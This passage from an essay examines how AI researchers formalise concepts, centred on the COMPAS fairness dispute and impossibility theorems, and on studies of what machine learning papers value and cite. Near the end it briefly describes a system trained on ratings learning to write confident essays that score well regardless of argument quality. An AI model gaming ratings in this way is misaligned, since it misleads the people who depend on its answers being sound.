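Masis doubts that Agre's technical project could have succeeded even with better programs. Heidegger distinguished a tool that is "ready-to-hand", like a hammer you use without noticing it, from an object that is "present-at-hand", like a hammer you stop to examine. Agre hoped to build something like the ready-to-hand relationship into a program. Pengi's "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" was an attempt at this, because it picked out a bee by its role in what the penguin was doing. Masis argues that human existence is open in a way that nobody can program, since any program turns that openness into another mechanism.

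Pengi's shortcomings are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Papert would have asked whether Masis had shown that no program could do it, or only that nobody had thought of one. Masis could answer that his argument concerns what it is to be a person, so a program that behaved just like a person would not refute it. But Agre thought criticism should give AI researchers some particular trouble to look for, and the argument would then give them none. Masis values Agre mainly for pushing technical people to become openly philosophical and aware of their history, and they can do that whether or not anyone ever programs readiness-to-hand.

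## What happened when researchers wrote formulas for fairness?

In Agre's time, AI researchers mostly formalised words for mental life, such as "plan" and "know". In the past decade, many computer scientists have also tried to formalise fairness, which philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have debated for much longer. If those fields make little progress because they lack exact methods, formulas should have helped. They did, but mainly by showing that the two sides of a famous argument wanted incompatible things.

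### Two ways to read one table

The argument began in 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an American news organisation's investigation of a risk score called COMPAS. A company called Northpointe sold the score to courts, which used it to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. COMPAS rates each person from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. It then looked up who had a new arrest within two years. The counts come from a companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

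| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest. Among those who had none, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk (805 of 1,795), but only 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 48% of white defendants as lower risk, but only 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

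Northpointe looked at the defendants with higher scores. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a higher score meant roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Northpointe concluded that the score was fair. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended COMPAS and blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics.

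Both sides could have described their standard in English as "the score is equally accurate for both races". That phrase doesn't specify whether to look for mistakes among people with no new arrest or among people with high scores, and readers can easily assume that a well-designed score would pass both tests.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two standards with a formula. It has four terms, in which "reoffend" means having a new arrest:

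- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score rates high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the score rates low risk.

Northpointe's standard, predictive parity, requires both groups to have the same positive predictive value. ProPublica's standard, error rate balance, requires them to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

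To derive the formula, take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score rightly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them as high risk. The other (1 − p)N don't reoffend, and the score wrongly flags FPR(1 − p)N of them. Among all the people it flags, a share PPV are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives:

FPR(1 − p)N / ((1 − FNR)pN) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

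N cancels, and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
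| Wrongly flagged (so that 60% of flags are right) | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who reoffend in each. But people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second.

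A designer can make the false positive rates equal only by giving up something else. Flagging another 160 people in the second group who won't reoffend would raise its rate to 40%. Only 180 of the 460 people flagged in that group would then reoffend, so a high-risk rating would be right 39% of the time, compared with 60% in the other group. The designer could instead flag fewer people in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova calculated that if the Broward score had the same PPV and the same false positive rate for both races, with the false positive rate set at the white defendants' level, it would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

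### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result about scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
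- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates.

To see why, suppose that in both groups, people who reoffend have an average score of 70% and people who don't have an average of 30%. In a group where 50% reoffend, the average score is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, as it should be. In a group where 30% reoffend, the average is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%, which is too high.

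Let b be the average score of people who reoffend and a the average score of people who don't. In a group with base rate p, calibration requires that p = pb + (1 − p)a, or p(1 − b) = (1 − p)a. Two groups with different base rates can have the same a and b only if a = 0 and b = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

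Critics and defenders of COMPAS had been arguing as though one side must have made a statistical mistake. Their two standards of fairness sound compatible, and the conflict is hard to notice until someone writes both as formulas and relates them through the base rate.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount that in the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. This history fits poorly with the view that the social sciences are vague, because the study of testing is a social science and it had an exact result of this kind some forty years before the COMPAS dispute.

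Exact definitions also didn't stop researchers from using bad data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had left too many people with new arrests in ProPublica's dataset, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the base rates and positive predictive values but hardly affects the false positive rates, because these depend only on people with no new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but many researchers had already used the data by the time Barenstein pointed out the error.

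### Arrests and crimes

The identity holds for any numbers, so someone has to check what the numbers measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that COMPAS uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, which doesn't account for false arrests or crimes that never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova also acknowledged this problem, citing FBI figures that police cleared (roughly, solved) 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

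Suppose that in each of two groups, 400 out of 1,000 people commit another crime. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood heavily and arrest 300 of its 400 reoffenders, but they arrest only 200 in the other group. The arrest data will show base rates of 30% and 20%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still wrongly rate the first group as more dangerous, which is a failure of construct validity.

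The error from using arrests to measure crime is also hard to detect. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk scores, but this would be false reassurance if those scores also use arrests. They contrast it with a system that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, which predicted how much patients would cost and treated this as a measure of how ill they were. Researchers could compare those predictions with patients' actual health, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. They can't check COMPAS in the same way, because nobody has a full list of who committed the crimes that police never solved.

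### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, made a broader criticism. They had worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they saw Agre, Suchman, Collins and Forsythe as having criticised an earlier generation of AI along similar lines. They argued that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, so researchers who treat it as a property of software will fall into one of five traps:

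| Trap | The mistake | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out the people who act on the output | A guarantee about racial disparities fails if judges follow the score only for some defendants |
| Portability | Reusing a solution made for another setting | A definition that suits hiring may not suit bail |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the full meaning of fairness | A program checks hiring rates and ignores the employer's reasons |
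| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges who see risk scores may put less weight on rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer involves technology | Nobody asks whether the court needs a score |

The formalism trap is the most relevant here. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics can't decide between conflicting definitions of fairness, so people have to consider where a program is used. If a program that screens job applications wrongly accepts someone, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects someone, that person loses a chance at the job. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep a person in jail, so equal false positive rates might matter most.

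They also doubt that any formula captures what fairness means, for three reasons. First, fairness is partly procedural. An American employer who fires someone because of their race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, though the outcome is the same. Second, fairness depends on context, because people need to know a society's history to tell which distinctions are wrongful. Third, fairness is contestable. People change laws and norms by arguing about them, and writing one definition into code takes a side in those arguments.

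One of their examples is the 80% rule, a guideline that American regulators use for hiring tests. Some computer scientists had turned it into a formal measure of bias. In law, the rule only starts the inquiry, so a program that checks the 80% threshold carries out only the first step. The employer can then answer that the test is relevant to the job, and the worker can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

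The points about context and contestability are good reasons not to fix one definition for every purpose, but they aren't reasons to avoid writing definitions down. Legislators write definitions down and amend them later. The procedural point is harder to answer with the formulas in the COMPAS dispute, because they use only counts of outcomes. Two courts could produce identical tables even if one weighed the evidence and the other acted on prejudice. Selbst and colleagues still want to use mathematics, but they suggest asking whose problem each definition solves and who had a say in choosing it.

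### The comparison with law

In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) accept that formalising a problem can make it clearer and easier to solve, and that weather forecasting would be impossible without it. They object to a way of thinking they call algorithmic formalism, which has three parts: seeing algorithms as neutral, considering only what can be expressed in an algorithm's terms, and assuming that algorithms suit every problem.

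They quote Chouldechova's description of the base rate as a constraint "we have no direct control over". That is reasonable for someone designing a score, as they partly concede. But a government may be able to change how many people reoffend, and it can certainly change whom the police arrest. It could also stop detaining people before trial. Asking only how to divide the errors leaves out all of these options.

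When critics point out what a formula omits, researchers often add another term. Green and Viljoen call this "formalist incorporation". In one of their examples, families had blocked a plan that an algorithm produced, and the researchers responded that they could model the families' concerns as "objectives within our general formulation". But the families might have wanted a say in whether to use the algorithm at all, which can't be added as an objective.

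Green and Viljoen compare this with the history of American law. From about 1860 to the First World War, many judges tried to deduce their decisions from a few general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with the liberty to make contracts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases". The legal realists who followed him argued that a principle such as liberty can support several incompatible decisions, so a judge who claims to deduce one of them is choosing among them. The realists got lawyers to consider the effects of legal rules as well as the rules themselves.

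The comparison works well for a company that picks one formula, satisfies it and calls its product fair, but less well for the researchers who proved the impossibility results. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a definition. Their theorems showed that "fair" covers competing demands and that someone has to choose between them, much as the realists had shown for "liberty".

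### In defence of the formulas

Getting rid of risk scores such as COMPAS would not remove the conflict, which Kleinberg and colleagues point out is the same whether an algorithm or human decision-makers assess the risk. Chouldechova's identity likewise applies to any way of sorting people into two categories, even tossing a coin. A judge who relies on experience will also make mistakes, and if base rates differ, those mistakes will violate either predictive parity or error rate balance. Chouldechova adds that statistical instruments tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and thinks it would be wrong to abandon them because of bad headlines.

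Supporters of algorithms also argue that a stated definition is easier to challenge than an unstated one. Green and Viljoen quote supporters who wrote that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles", and reply that this makes explicit only the choices that appear in the formula. Jacobs and Wallach think the COMPAS dispute was really about values, and that conducting it in mathematics hid the choice from the people the score affects most.

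The COMPAS case gives some support to both sides. Northpointe did not publish the full mathematics of its score, so defendants could hardly challenge it. But reporters used public records and simple arithmetic to show how its errors differed by race, which started a national argument. They would have found it much harder to check the errors of judges who never wrote down how risky they thought each defendant was.

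### Hard choices

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot remove the vagueness in values such as safety and fairness. They start from an old puzzle. If you take grains from a heap of sand one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers think there is an exact answer that we don't know. Others think nothing in the world favours one cutoff over another. A third view is that the cutoff depends on what a community of speakers has agreed to call a heap.

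Dobbe and colleagues find the same three attitudes among people who work on AI. Those who believe in a hidden boundary try to learn it by observing what people prefer. Those who think values have no single correct ranking tend to defend people's right to refuse a system. Those who think communities draw the boundary look for shared definitions, such as standard tests for bias. Dobbe and colleagues think each group misses something the others notice.

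Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally, but in such different ways that neither is better. They aren't exactly equal either, because then a slight improvement to one would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to make such choices with the people affected, and to give those people a way to object and reopen the question after a system is in use.

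Predictive parity and error rate balance are both exactly defined, so vagueness may not be the best description of what went wrong over COMPAS. Making the definitions more exact wouldn't bring the two sides any closer. But the choice between the two definitions does look like a hard choice in Chang's sense, so there is still a case for deliberation. People may deliberate for a long time without agreeing, though, while the court needs a cutoff soon. The identity still helps them by ruling out some of the compromises they might otherwise spend time on.

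### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from whether a score can be perfectly fair to how unfair it has to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For outcomes with two possible values, such as reoffending or not, they prove that:

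miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × (share of group 1 among those who reoffend − share of group 1 among those who don't)

The terms on the left are weighted totals of how far the score violates the conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

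For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 30%, the first group makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffend and about 41.7% of those who don't, a difference of about 0.21. If the MSE is 0.2, the unfairness budget is 0.2 times that difference, or about 0.042. Halving the MSE halves the budget, so designers can reduce total unfairness by making the score more accurate. If they adjust a score without changing its accuracy, they only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and Elzayn and Goldin found that many existing methods largely do this.

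"Budget" is a slightly misleading name because violations in opposite directions cancel out, so a score could have a small total and still be very unfair to some people. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this and don't claim that such cancelling is ethically acceptable. They also show that the conflict need not arise for outcomes with more than two values, such as income.

Smola and Smola prove that passing a finite checklist of criteria never certifies a model as fair. Imagine two groups of loan applicants with the same average income. In one group, everyone earns $30,000. In the other, half earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000. A test that compares averages shows no difference, but one that compares the share earning over $40,000 does. As long as the groups' data differ at all, they will fail some further test. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is possible, with some loss of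 predictive power.

The proof treats every difference between the groups as a possible violation. But if the groups differed only in how many people live at even-numbered addresses, few would call that unfair. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and people were already arguing about that before anyone wrote a checklist.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the fixed base rates that Green and Viljoen criticised and allows people to change their behaviour in response to the rule that classifies them. It finds that predictive parity and error rate balance can then both hold. By Chouldechova's identity, this can happen with an imperfect rule only if the base rates end up equal, so the rule has to change behaviour enough to close the gap. Green and Viljoen might call this formalist incorporation again, since it answers a criticism of the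 model with a bigger model, but the change supports their point that the base rate was an assumption.

Researchers have also taken up the less mathematical side of the debate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), for example, applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions about measurement to language models used to judge the quality of other models' answers.

### What was left to decide

Researchers used the formulas to show that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the errors COMPAS made. They also showed that no score could have satisfied both of them so long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. It is hard to see how anyone could have established the second result without mathematics.

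A court still has to decide whether it is worse to jail someone who would not have committed a crime or to release someone who then commits one. It also has to decide how far to trust arrest records, and whether to detain people because of a prediction at all. Better evidence about policing, which social scientists are most likely to provide, would help with the arrest records. The other two questions were already hard before anyone wrote a formula, and the difficulty did not come from philosophers and lawyers being too vague.

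## Do machine learning researchers still prize formalisation above other methods?

The researchers who wrote formulas for fairness were formalising an everyday word, as Agre's colleagues had done with "plan" and "know". Much of AI's recent progress has come from a different method. To make a program that finds cats in photographs, for example, researchers collect photographs that people have labelled and train a neural network until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Nobody has written a definition of "cat" that lets a program do this.

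There is still a formula in this procedure. For each photograph, the network gives some probability p to the correct label, and the training program computes a loss:

loss = −ln p

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when shown a cat, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives "cat" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. Researchers then count how many new photographs the network labels correctly.

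The training rule and the final count are exact, but nobody has formalised what a cat is. By Agre's broad standard this is still technical formalisation, because explicit rules determine everything the program does. But machine learning researchers skip the step he thought was central, restating the idea itself in exact terms. They also usually defend their work by pointing to a score, whereas McCarthy could defend a set of axioms by showing what followed from them.

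### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a paper he had written with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reported that he complained in his speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular way to speed up the training of neural networks. Suppose that one unit in a network outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four photographs. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, which is 5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24. The results are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which the network then rescales by amounts it learns. The procedure is exact. Its inventors said it worked because it reduced "internal covariate shift", roughly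 the way each layer's inputs keep changing while the earlier layers learn. Rahimi wanted a theorem or an experiment to support this explanation, and a proper definition of the term.

A 2018 experiment supported him. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added random noise after the normalisation, so that the inputs kept shifting, and the networks still trained well. Researchers had been using the technique successfully for about three years with an explanation that was probably wrong.

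Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, found the word "alchemy" insulting and mistaken. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good, but replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm, because researchers had neglected neural networks for years despite good evidence that they worked.

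Rahimi's reply, *Response to Yann LeCun*, made the disagreement look smaller. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun had learned from running many experiments. He didn't think the problem was a lack of theory, and wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". So even the loudest critic of loose methods was not asking for formalisation above all else.

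Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by a computer scientist who teaches cryptography, also compares that field's early history to alchemy. LeCun's reply would be weaker if applied to cryptography. Researchers can test an image classifier on new images, but an untried attack may still break a cipher that has survived every attack so far. Cryptographers therefore have good reason to want an exact definition of security and a proof based on stated assumptions. Whether a good test score is enough depends on whether the test resembles actual use.

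### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton went further than LeCun in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He wrote that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He argued that AI researchers had spent seventy years building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and tended to help at first, but programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs as computers got faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

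Sutton's argument counts against the neats' carefully chosen axioms as well as the scruffies' hundreds of improvised tricks. It doesn't reject mathematics, since search and learning are themselves mathematical procedures. Sutton wanted researchers to formalise ways of finding things out rather than what people already know.

Sutton also gave a new reason for ignoring other fields. Agre's colleagues thought that psychologists and philosophers were not exact enough. On Sutton's view, a linguist's theory of grammar could be exact and correct and still be of little use to someone building a translation program, because a large enough network can learn what it needs from text. But this is a claim about how to build things, and a program that translates well does not provide a theory of how grammar works.

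### What researchers praise in their own papers

Rahimi, LeCun and Sutton were arguing about what researchers should value. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, tried to find out what they do value. They took 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all from NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and ICML, another leading conference. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the writers presented as desirable. These were the most common:

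| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation, or working on new data and tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Exact definition and proof are not among the top six values that Birhane and colleagues found in machine learning papers. Those six are much closer to "quantitative" and "working", two terms of praise that people tend to confuse with "formal". Some researchers still appeal to theory. One of the sentences that the study prints as random examples recommends a method for its "theoretically sound grounds", and adds that it also beat its rivals in two experiments. Of the papers studied, 68% did not mention any need outside the research community, and 98% did not refer to possible harms.

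Pairs of readers checked each other on 40% of the papers. They agreed 87.0% of the time about which values were present, but their score was only 0.45 out of 1 after correcting for chance. They had 75 values to look for and most sentences express only a few, so two readers will often agree by marking the same values absent. They agreed more about the order of the values, scoring 0.80 out of 1, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

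Highly cited papers aren't typical, and researchers write introductions partly to please reviewers. Birhane and colleagues chose such papers for that reason, to learn what researchers think their community wants. They also expected some readers to distrust their method of close reading, and warned that people used to numbers may mistake the study of "imprecise subject matter" for "imprecise study". Evidently they thought this imprecision diagnosis was still common enough in 2022 to need an answer.

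Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study with a cruder method. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, they used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency and performance, so AI researchers are not unusual among computer scientists in valuing performance. Understanding a phenomenon and grounding work in theory, which the study counted as a single value, did not stand out in AI.

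The word lists were moderately accurate. They scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the value, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But abstracts are written partly to promote the work, so a researcher who cares deeply about theory may still lead with performance results if that gets the paper accepted.

### Whom language researchers cite

If researchers now judge their work mainly by its performance, they may have less use for other fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, examined this for natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language and has long-standing ties to linguistics. They traced about 3.1 million citations from roughly 77,000 papers and measured how widely these were spread over 23 fields:

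diversity = 1 − (sum of the squares of each field's share)

If every citation goes to one field, the diversity is 1 − 1² = 0. If 80% go to computer science and 20% to linguistics, it is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If half go to computer science and a quarter each to linguistics and psychology, it is about 0.63.

The diversity of citations in language research fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest on record. Computer science's share of the citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, psychology received 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Among citations outside computer science, linguistics' share fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology grew. Wahle and colleagues attribute the growth of mathematics to neural networks, which rely on it heavily. So language researchers turned more often to one formal field, mathematics,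 as they turned away from linguistics.

These figures are shares, so they can fall even if researchers engage with other fields as much as before. If one paper has 20 references and a later one has 53, and each cites 9 works from outside computer science, the outside share drops from 45% to 17%. Computer scientists also publish much more about language than they used to, so there is more computer science work on the subject to cite.

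### Who writes about society

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, looked at who was writing the papers. They collected 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and trained a program to pick out sentences about ethical values or public issues, such as privacy or misinformation. They sorted the teams by what each author had published before. These are the shares of all such sentences that each kind of team wrote:

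| Team | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Other mixed teams | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two. It covers teams with natural scientists or medical researchers. Some of these teams also had social scientists, so the fall to 3.8% somewhat overstates the decline in social scientists' participation.

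The article contradicts itself about how common mixed teams are. Its text puts them at about 75% of the total, but the caption of the matching graph has computer-science-only teams in the majority every year. The other numbers support the caption. On average, 7.8% of the sentences in papers by computer scientists alone were about society, compared with 12.5% to 20.9% for the various mixed teams. Suppose that the mixed teams averaged 13%, that papers are equally long, and that computer scientists alone wrote a quarter of them. Their share of the sentences about society would then be:

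(0.25 × 7.8) / (0.25 × 7.8 + 0.75 × 13) ≈ 17%

If they wrote three-quarters of the papers, the same calculation gives 64%, which fits the reported range of 49.0% to 71.2%. The 75% therefore almost certainly belongs to the teams made up only of computer scientists.

A falling share of social scientists does not necessarily mean that computer scientists see no need for them. Markus and colleagues suggest other explanations. Conferences began asking authors to discuss the effects of their work, which led more computer scientists to write about society. Researchers may also have moved from basic methods to applications. A new group of people also combines computing with social science, and someone who studies elections but has published almost entirely in computer science would count as a computer scientist here.

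Researchers may also ignore sociology because they are under commercial pressure to improve a product, without having any opinion of the field. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that AI research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than research in universities, and had more influence.

Citation counts and author lists can't establish contempt, because they don't record why people did not cite or recruit someone. Those reasons might be found in referees' reports or hiring discussions. The counts and lists do show that many computer scientists now write about social questions without a social scientist on the team. The measure is a poor guide to the quality of this work, because it includes papers that touch on a public issue only briefly, for example by using political tweets as data.

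### What researchers say they want

There is better evidence about attitudes from people who asked. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing. They asked whether people agreed with a series of statements, and then asked them to guess how many of their colleagues would agree:

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess |
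|---|---|---|
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| There is too much focus on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| There is too much focus on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

The last statement is a strong version of Sutton's lesson, and far fewer researchers believed it than their colleagues assumed. The answers about other disciplines are hard to reconcile with widespread contempt for them. The researchers' misjudgement of their colleagues is also a reason for caution about Agre's memoir. If researchers at MIT in the 1980s were as badly mistaken about each other's views, a few confident people could have made scorn for other fields seem more common than it was.

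The 327 respondents were only about 5% of the researchers Michael and colleagues wanted to reach. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter, and people who dislike the direction of their field may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. Most respondents worked at universities, where 85% wanted to draw more on other disciplines, compared with 68% in industry. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some respondents may since have changed their minds about scaling.

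It is also easy to agree that one's field should learn more from others. Michael and colleagues wondered why there was so little interdisciplinary work if so many people wanted it. They suggested that the answers might be partly wishful thinking, and that researchers may not know how to get useful results from such work. Markus and colleagues cite a newer survey of AI researchers, *Visions, Values, Voices* by Cian O'Donovan and others (2025), with a similar result. According to their summary, researchers wanted the technology to reflect human values but still paid limited attention to social scientists' findings.

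Together with the citation data, this suggests a milder attitude than the one Agre remembered. Many researchers seem to think that other fields have something to offer, but their own field gives them little reason to look for it. They can publish a paper based on a benchmark score within months, whereas they may need years to learn enough sociology to use it well, and reviewers may not know how to judge the resulting work.

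### Three students and a data-cleaning exercise

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe what such a culture was like for three graduate students with training in computer science. Over six months, the three recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences, looked for common themes, and wrote up three episodes.

One took place in an introductory data science course, where students had to predict insurance risk from medical records. The assignment first told them to remove people whose data were too far from the norm. The three noticed that they belonged to the groups being removed. A discussion question asked the class to think about the people they were removing, but an automatic grader still required the reduced data. For the final project, students competed on a leaderboard and could use any method they liked.

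Raman and colleagues object to abstraction, by which they mean leaving out some details and emphasising others, only when it is done without regard to the purpose. A teacher could fairly reply that some odd records have to go. If a record gives a patient's age as 430, it contains a typing mistake. But a statistical rule may also flag a patient with a rare disease, and an insurer's program will eventually have to deal with such patients. Telling errors from rare cases takes knowledge of medicine and of how people recorded the data, which the assignment did not require.

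They argue that abstraction has also become a social norm that affects how researchers treat each other. Established researchers advised them against being seen as "merely" the "ethics person" in a laboratory, because colleagues might overlook their technical skills. They also write, citing Agre, that AI researchers value mathematical and quantitative formalisation above other forms of knowledge.

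This is close to Agre's account and has similar weaknesses. Three friends with similar concerns chose and interpreted the episodes, and nobody else who was present gives their side. To protect people's privacy, they left out details that would help a reader judge what happened. They don't claim to have a general theory. They had also read Agre, so their agreement with him is not fully independent. But the grader is a useful example of how a course can teach students to ignore a concern without anyone expressing scorn for it. The teacher raised the ethical question, and probably meant it seriously, but the marks didn't depend on the answer.

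### Answers that can be checked

The focus on measured performance has produced its most dramatic results in mathematics. AI systems resolved many open problems there in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem.

A mathematical answer can be far easier to check than to find. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other positive fifth powers. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample:

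27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a few minutes. A long proof takes more work to check, but a proof assistant can do most of that work.

Easy checking also helps in training. Developers can have a model attempt many problems, use a program to mark the answers, and reinforce whatever led to the correct ones, all without a theory of mathematical insight. LeCun's side of the alchemy dispute can therefore cite a method that nobody fully understands but that produces proofs, which are among the most exact forms of human knowledge.

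Philosophy and the social sciences would not necessarily advance as quickly if they were equally exact, because a subject can be exact and still have no standard for checking answers. Both sides in Newcomb's problem can state their arguments as mathematics, and a program could confirm that each calculation is correct, but no program can mark "take one box" right or wrong until people agree on what makes a choice rational.

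Developers can still score answers to such questions by having people or another model rate them. A system trained on these ratings learns to give answers that get high ratings. If confident, well-organised essays are rated highly, it will write those, whether or not their arguments are good. The score would look as exact as one in mathematics, but it would have the same problem with construct validity as many benchmarks.

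Most subjects include some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. A historian can check whether a letter exists, whether a quotation is accurate and whether the dates are consistent, and AI systems could do a lot of this work. It is much harder to check how far bad harvests, rather than unpopular taxes, caused a revolution. A philosopher can use a proof assistant to confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true.

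If AI makes checkable work quick and easy, historians and philosophers might have more time for the rest of their work, or they might drift towards the questions that AI can answer.

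## How do AI safety researchers treat philosophy and the social sciences?

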